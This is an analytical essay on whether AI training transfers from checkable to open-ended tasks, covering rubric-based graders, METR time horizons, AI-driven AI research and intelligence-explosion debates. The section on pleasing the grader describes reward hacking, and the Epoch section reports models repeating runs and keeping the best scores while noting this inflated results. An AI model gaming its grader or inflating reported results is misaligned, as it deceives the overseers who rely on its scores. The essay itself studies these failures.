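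The experiment may make transfer look easier than it is. The starting model had not yet learned to answer requests properly, so almost any reward could improve it in several areas. Practice on just 1,000 open-ended requests raised the mathematics score to 76.4, well over half of the full gain. That suggests the training mostly brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining. But the share of mathematics problems with faulty reasoning also fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so the training improved more than the presentation of the answers.

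The same pattern appeared in a larger model with 8 billion parameters, and when a different language model judged the conversations, although that judge gave much lower scores. These results all concern single replies of at most a few pages. Yin and colleagues did not test the multi-step work that matters most in strategy.

### Grading answers against written criteria

If skill learned on checkable tasks carries over only partly, open-ended domains need their own rewards. The main substitute for a checker is a language model that grades each answer against a written list of criteria, often called a rubric. A rubric lets developers see why an answer scored badly, whereas a reward model like the one Yin and colleagues used returns only a single number.

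*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the investment company Vanguard built such a grader. Their model rewrites a customer's question as a search query, and a search program then looks for documents that answer it.

1. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions by whether the search found an answer, and explained what made each rewrite good or bad.
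2. The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria. A rewrite should keep the meaning of the question, keep important names and numbers, be specific, and be well formed.
3. They checked that a language model applying the criteria ranked rewrites in the same order as the experts.
4. They trained the rewriting model on the grades, combined with a score for what the search had found.

The grader gives each criterion c a mark s of 0, 1 or 2, and experts decide its weight w. The weights add up to 1, so the grade lies between 0 and 1:

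grade = Σ w(c) · s(c) / 2

Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a customer asks, "Can I take money out of my old pension plan at 56 without a penalty?" The rewrite "pension withdrawal penalty age 56 former employer" might get marks of 2, 2, 1 and 2, for a grade of 0.9. "Pension rules" might get 1, 1, 0 and 2, for a grade of 0.45. If neither query finds the right document, both get the same pass-or-fail reward, but the first still gets a higher graded reward.

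The combined reward gave the model something to learn from much more often. The model wrote eight rewrites of each question, and it could learn from a group only if some rewrites earned a higher reward than others. This happened in 44% of groups with the combined reward, compared with only 6.5% with a pass-or-fail reward. The share of questions for which the search put the right document among its first three results rose by up to 6%.

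That is a modest gain on a fairly easy case. Bansal and colleagues designed the method for work without an answer key, but they tested it on public questions with known answers, and part of the reward depended on how many of the retrieved documents contained the answer. The test provides little evidence of how well criteria alone would work in a domain where nobody has the answers.

### How a model learns to please the grader

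Training raises a model's grades, but not always by improving its answers. Suppose a military plan is graded partly on whether it considers how the enemy might respond. A grader can easily tell whether the plan has a paragraph on this, but not whether the response it describes is likely. The model will learn to include the paragraph, and it may also learn to describe a passive enemy, because that makes the rest of the plan look better.

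Bansal and colleagues had to guard against a simpler trick, which was to copy the customer's question word for word. A copy keeps all of the question's meaning, names and numbers, so it does well on two of the four criteria without helping the search. Before training, they checked that the grader ranked copies below good rewrites. They also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point, to keep it from producing odd text that earned high grades.

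When experts check the grader before training, they see only the kinds of answers the model gives at that stage. Later the model will produce answers unlike those, and training will reinforce the ones the grader wrongly scores highly, as happened with Meta's advertising model AdLlama. Experts therefore have to grade fresh samples during training to catch these mistakes.

Human expertise also limits what the criteria can reward. In Vanguard's case, experts could see within minutes whether a document answered a question. Officers who write criteria for a war plan have to rely on past wars and their own theories. A model could learn to satisfy those criteria more consistently than any officer does, and that might be very useful. But it would get no reward for a good idea that the criteria leave out, which is Silver and Sutton's objection to rewards based on human judgement.

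### METR's November 2026 update

Companies already train their models on a mixture of checkable and open-ended work, so another way to look for transfer is to compare how finished models do on each. METR, the nonprofit that had maintainers review AI agents' code, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The standard method fits a curve of this form:

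P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and β is 0.7, the model completes 80% of ten-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 33% of 80-hour tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20, using much longer and more open-ended tasks than the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on METR's measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

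Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Yet METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and the models of a year ago as "clearly below the bar". The two verdicts are hard to reconcile, unless a design can meet the minimum standard and still not be one METR would use. Either way, models have improved at this task within a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

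The trend on checkable tasks is better supported, though the horizons themselves are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But people differ so much in speed that a systematic error as large as that variation would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%.

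Equal multiples of task length may also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

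Time horizons also vary for reasons unrelated to checking. METR found earlier that they were about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A program can often check these tasks. The models did badly partly because they misread the screen.

### Is there a growing chasm?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks that are easy to check. But they think there is "a growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. Their claim is that AI improves unevenly, and they expect it to keep improving quickly.

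Their main evidence is an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan helped run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI research papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, computing power for experiments and internet access. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

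The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed ideas much like the original researchers' and tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

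Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have since come out. Reviewers may also be harsh when they know an AI wrote a paper and have answered the same question their own way. Still, the failures were severe enough that bias is unlikely to explain them.

Other results also point to a gap between benchmarks and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tested the company's agents on tasks from its own researchers. The agents completed 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate the horizons of OpenAI's and Google's models. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times the horizon Google observed in its own.

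But it isn't clear that the difficulty of checking explains this gap. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Inference software is relatively easy to test for correct outputs and speed. Real tasks also differ from benchmarks in other ways, such as unclear instructions and large amounts of existing code that an agent has to understand first.

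Some of the failures in the research experiment were also easy to check. The agents ignored the paper's strict page limit and instructions about how long to spend exploring. A program can count pages and hours, so developers could train agents to do better at both. It is much harder to design a reward for recognising that a research question deserves a more ambitious experiment.

AI has also done well at some work unlike benchmarks or mathematics problems. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, because the agent lost track of where it had stored some login details. Persuasion is an even clearer exception, since commercial models beat expert debaters without special training on listeners' reactions. They won through speed, much as Yudkowsky and Soares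 would expect.

A model can also partly succeed at an open-ended task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on a list of criteria based on what Epoch expects of people. A model could reach that score and still complete few of the tasks well enough to replace a person, if most of its attempts had one serious flaw.

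So there is good evidence of a gap, but much less evidence that it is growing. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents at only one point in time, which can't establish a trend. METR found improvement on both sides, but nobody can convert "borderline above the bar" into hours to see which side improved faster. Naam found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. This supports Kapoor and colleagues on real work, though it covers only four months at one company.

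The research experiment also gives some reason to think that graders could narrow the gap. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The language models were better at recognising weak research than at avoiding it, and training needs a grader with that advantage. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings. Training them on rewards from the same reviewers might teach them to design better experiments, or only to write caveats that the reviewers accept.

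## AI research, and whether it can reduce the need for feedback

Practice on mathematics and programming carries over only partly to open-ended work, but it might help indirectly. An AI that became good enough at AI research could invent a learning algorithm that needs much less experience than present ones, and could then learn from the few results that medicine or politics provides. Bostrom calls this skill intelligence amplification. Some researchers expect it to build on itself, as each improved AI speeds up the next improvement. They call this a software intelligence explosion because it would come from better programs running on roughly the same chips.

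### Experiments that need only a computer

To test a new training method, researchers train one small model with it and another with the old method, then compare how well the two predict text neither was trained on. A program scores the models and no laboratory is needed, so an AI can run whole experiments by itself, many at once.

The main obstacle is the size of large training runs. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training, and costs $2.50 an hour. A small trial of 10^20 operations then takes one chip about three days and costs about $170. A large training run of 10^25 operations takes 10,000 chips about a month and costs about $17 million. Researchers therefore test most ideas only in small trials and use the results as a proxy for how the ideas would perform in a large model.

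In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research nonprofit Forethought gives a hypothetical example of how small trials can mislead. A design called mixture of experts uses only part of the network for each token. It might be just 1.1 times as efficient as the standard design in a trial of 10^20 operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A developer who ran only the small trial could discard it in favour of a trick that is 1.2 times as efficient at every size.

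Testing a method at several sizes helps. If its advantage grew steadily, it would be about 1.1, 1.4 and 1.8 in runs of 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 operations, so researchers could see the trend using about a thousandth of the full run's compute. But this works only for methods whose benefit changes smoothly with size, and a method can also fail at a size nobody has tried.

### Choosing experiments: AI against 24 experts

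In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well 20 AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight research tasks on subjects such as selecting text for pretraining. The model designs each experiment. The same coding agent then writes the code for every model, runs it on one H100 and reports the result, so the models' programming skill does not affect the comparison. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of chip time within five days.

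The researchers recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI advice, and the best attempt set the standard. The main measure is

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed / chip time the model needed

for the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

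Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, though the true figure could plausibly be between 1.15 and 4.4. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123, including their pay. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration. Models have quickly become more efficient at reaching expert-level scores, but the slower trend is a better indicator of how far they will get beyond those scores.

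Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check, with accurate scores that usually arrive in under ten minutes. On four tasks they also hid the scoring method and the scores, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few tasks, and the experts in the comparison had seen their scores. Still, the drop fits the general pattern that AI does worse without clear feedback.

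The best experts also handled noise better. They first measured how much the result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Another model sorted 540 of the AI models' final submissions by originality. Many combined or adapted published techniques, but none contained a major component that was new to the literature. No expert submission contained one either, so these tasks may not have required one.

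### Inventing methods and choosing questions

Epoch AI tested invention more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), it gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to find a new way of training a language model after pretraining. It judged the results against a technique that people had recently published and neither model had seen.

Sol achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods, after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although they acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the results.

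The comparison is biased against the models, because published techniques are the successes among many human attempts, and it covers only one technique. But together with the two rejected research papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote, it suggests that models have advanced further in efficient tuning than in invention.

An AI's choice of research question is harder to test. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the field's broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. This test favors resemblance to human choices, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly. Asking experts to judge proposals has a similar drawback, and the experts often disagree. For 92 comparisons between AI safety proposals,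 Anthropic estimates that researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

### How much AI research AI already does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how much of its research AI performs. The proposal uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

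Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a news report from the Chinese outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude examined how staff and AI carried out the work, and a separate Claude model assigned levels of AI involvement. Over 90% of the work reached at least level 3, where AI does large parts under close direction, and none reached level 5.

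The model was therefore rating its own contribution, and the figure measures who did the work, not how much progress resulted. If the 26% had previously taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, all else equal. Help with the other tasks would increase that speedup, while waiting for large training runs would reduce it.

METR looked at the results instead, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that an index of benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when other companies'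 models were included.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

METR's tentative guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company with faster researchers would also give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses the formula

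progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes both people and AI. To double progress with labour alone, a company needs about 3.5 times as much of it. If the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, doubling labour is enough. An analyst who overlooks the extra chips will therefore give AI too much credit.

Even so, AI is probably speeding up AI research, and METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it does not show whether the faster research is also producing better strategists.

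### Does every skill need practice?

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that even fully automated AI research would not quickly lead to an AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to score ever higher on its own tests without learning to run a large company or cure Alzheimer's disease.

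The argument assumes that AI gets good only at what it can practise. Reed points to a company that builds exercises AI developers use to train their models, where an engineer may spend a week on an exercise that corrects one observed failure. If practice produced general ability, developers would not need to fix failures one by one.

Davidson agrees in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that trained networks transfer badly, but replies that learning algorithms transfer very well. The procedure behind AlphaZero, for example, worked for both chess and Go. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and gathering, but people can also learn string theory.

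AlphaZero and the Transformer show that an algorithm can work in a new domain, but not that it can do so with little experience there. AlphaZero had to play millions of matches to learn each game, and Stratego required a different method. The brain is better evidence for Davidson's view because it can learn in new domains and does so quickly.

Reed's premise is too strong, since commercial language models were more persuasive than expert debaters without having practised on listeners. But their advantage came from speed, not from discovering a better way to persuade people.

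### Data that does not exist

Even a learner that needs less data needs some, and Reed thinks none exists for most important tasks. People have written a great deal about negotiating and managing, but almost nobody has recorded every step of doing either. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", Reed writes, meaning that programmers share their code on GitHub but founders keep no comparable record of how they raised money from investors. Training on advice about such tasks is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text that programmers share is the work itself.

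Davidson expects AI companies to collect the missing records once they have an algorithm that can learn from a modest amount. He sees four ways to get one:

- New training algorithms could extract more from each example.
- Models could learn more from what they read and do while working, without retraining.
- An AI could turn a few real records into many artificial examples.
- Automated researchers could search for an approach unlike today's neural networks.

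There is little evidence so far that AI research has reduced the need for feedback. Reed cites analysts who attribute most gains in training efficiency to better data, and Davidson admits that it is unclear how much language models' sample efficiency has improved. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that models that repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, showed little sign of learning from experience. People's ability to learn from experience shows that much better learning is possible, but not how soon automated research would find a way to achieve it.

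### Markets, voters and invented worlds

Reed argues that nobody can simulate a market or an electorate well enough to replace the missing experience. People reveal what they want by choosing, so part of the information does not exist until they have a real product or candidate in front of them. For the same reason, an AI doing research in a data centre, with only its own election test to go by, could not tell whether a new algorithm had made its successor better at winning elections.

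Davidson's plan requires a learner that can work out what voters want soon after it starts dealing with them, so developers would not need to simulate voters. They would build the algorithm using some digital tasks, such as programming, and then test it on very different ones, such as an online role-playing game or a government's computer system. They would also include a few real-world tasks, and keep revising the algorithm until it did well on all of them.

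Developers could invent thousands of small worlds, each with its own hidden rules, and let the learner try only ten times in each. They would then get plenty of feedback on the learning algorithm, even though the learner would get little in any one world. Reed objects that developers can't judge such an algorithm without a realistic variety of problems. As with racing drones trained on varied simulated motors, much depends on whether real conditions fall within the range covered in training. A learner trained in invented worlds might cope with real voters if they behaved like some of the invented ones. Otherwise, it might draw confident but wrong conclusions.

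### Davidson's concessions

Davidson concedes that better-than-human data is harder to make. Developers now improve their data by filtering out poor writing, paying experts for demonstrations and turning existing software into exercises. These methods all draw on what people already know. To go further, an AI has to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual, or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Programming has many such problems, but a diplomatic strategy is hard to check, and thinking about it for longer may only elaborate the same mistake.

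A new method also has no body of human writing for models to learn from. Models learned how the Transformer works from millions of articles, discussions and programs. If an AI invents a replacement, later models will have only what AI has written about it, and current models need many varied examples to master an idea. An AI that matches human researchers on today's methods could therefore fall behind them on methods it invents.

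Davidson expects both problems to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the total time.

The conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same. If it doubled at each step, from 1 to 2 to 4, every improvement would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate. Davidson thinks each step faces roughly the same handicap, but nobody has yet observed a series of improvements beyond human level that could settle this. He also concedes that a data shortage might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

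### Three hundred years of work in four months

To show how quickly companies could collect real-world data, Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months. This would produce about 333 years of data per occupation, or more than eight 40-year careers. People become competent at most jobs in far less time, so a learner with human sample efficiency should have more than enough data.

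This is convincing for work made up of short tasks. If 1,000 salespeople each make 20 calls a day for 85 working days, the recordings will contain 1.7 million calls and their results. Telling a 10% success rate from an 11% one takes about 15,000 calls in total, so an AI could compare many techniques if the salespeople varied them enough.

A four-month recording can't show both the beginning and the end of a two-year project. About one project in six will finish during the four months, which gives some 167 results, but the decisions behind them may have been made long before recording began. Old emails and accounts would fill some of the gaps. Recording 10,000 people instead would produce more results but still no complete project, which would take at least two years to record.

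The recordings also show what people already do. Training on them could make an AI as capable as a good employee. Davidson's claim that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of an intelligence explosion requires no more than that. To surpass good employees, the AI would have to learn which choices led to better results, and then try choices that no employee had made.

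Companies may also refuse to share what makes them successful. Davidson suggests exclusive deals, under which an AI trained on a company's records works only for that company. A government could make the same arrangement for its army, but its AI would then learn only from that army's experience.

### Learning from ten cases

Some strategic questions have only a handful of relevant cases, however many people wear cameras. Suppose ten leaders in nuclear crises have issued a certain kind of warning, and the opponent backed down seven times. A learner begins undecided between two theories, that such warnings work 70% of the time or 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the results favour the first theory by

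(0.7^7 × 0.3^3) / 0.5^10 ≈ 2.3 to 1

The learner should therefore be about 69% confident in the first theory. No algorithm can justify more confidence from these ten results alone, so even a perfect learner would know little more than a careful historian. The calculation also relies on two favorable assumptions, that the crises were alike and that leaders did not save their warnings for opponents who were likely to give in.

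Human-level sample efficiency would still help, because the records of a crisis contain much more than its outcome. Letters, minutes and recordings show what each side feared and how it interpreted the other's signals. An AI could also draw on experience of ordinary bargaining, as a foreign minister does, and it could adjust to a particular opponent within days.

But people already learn this efficiently, so matching them would only remove the AI's disadvantage. Its advantage would come from running many copies. A thousand copies working in a thousand companies could pool a thousand years of experience in one year, though only after the deployment that Reed says is necessary. The same approach would work in hospitals or courts, where similar cases come up every day, but it would add nothing to the record of nuclear crises.
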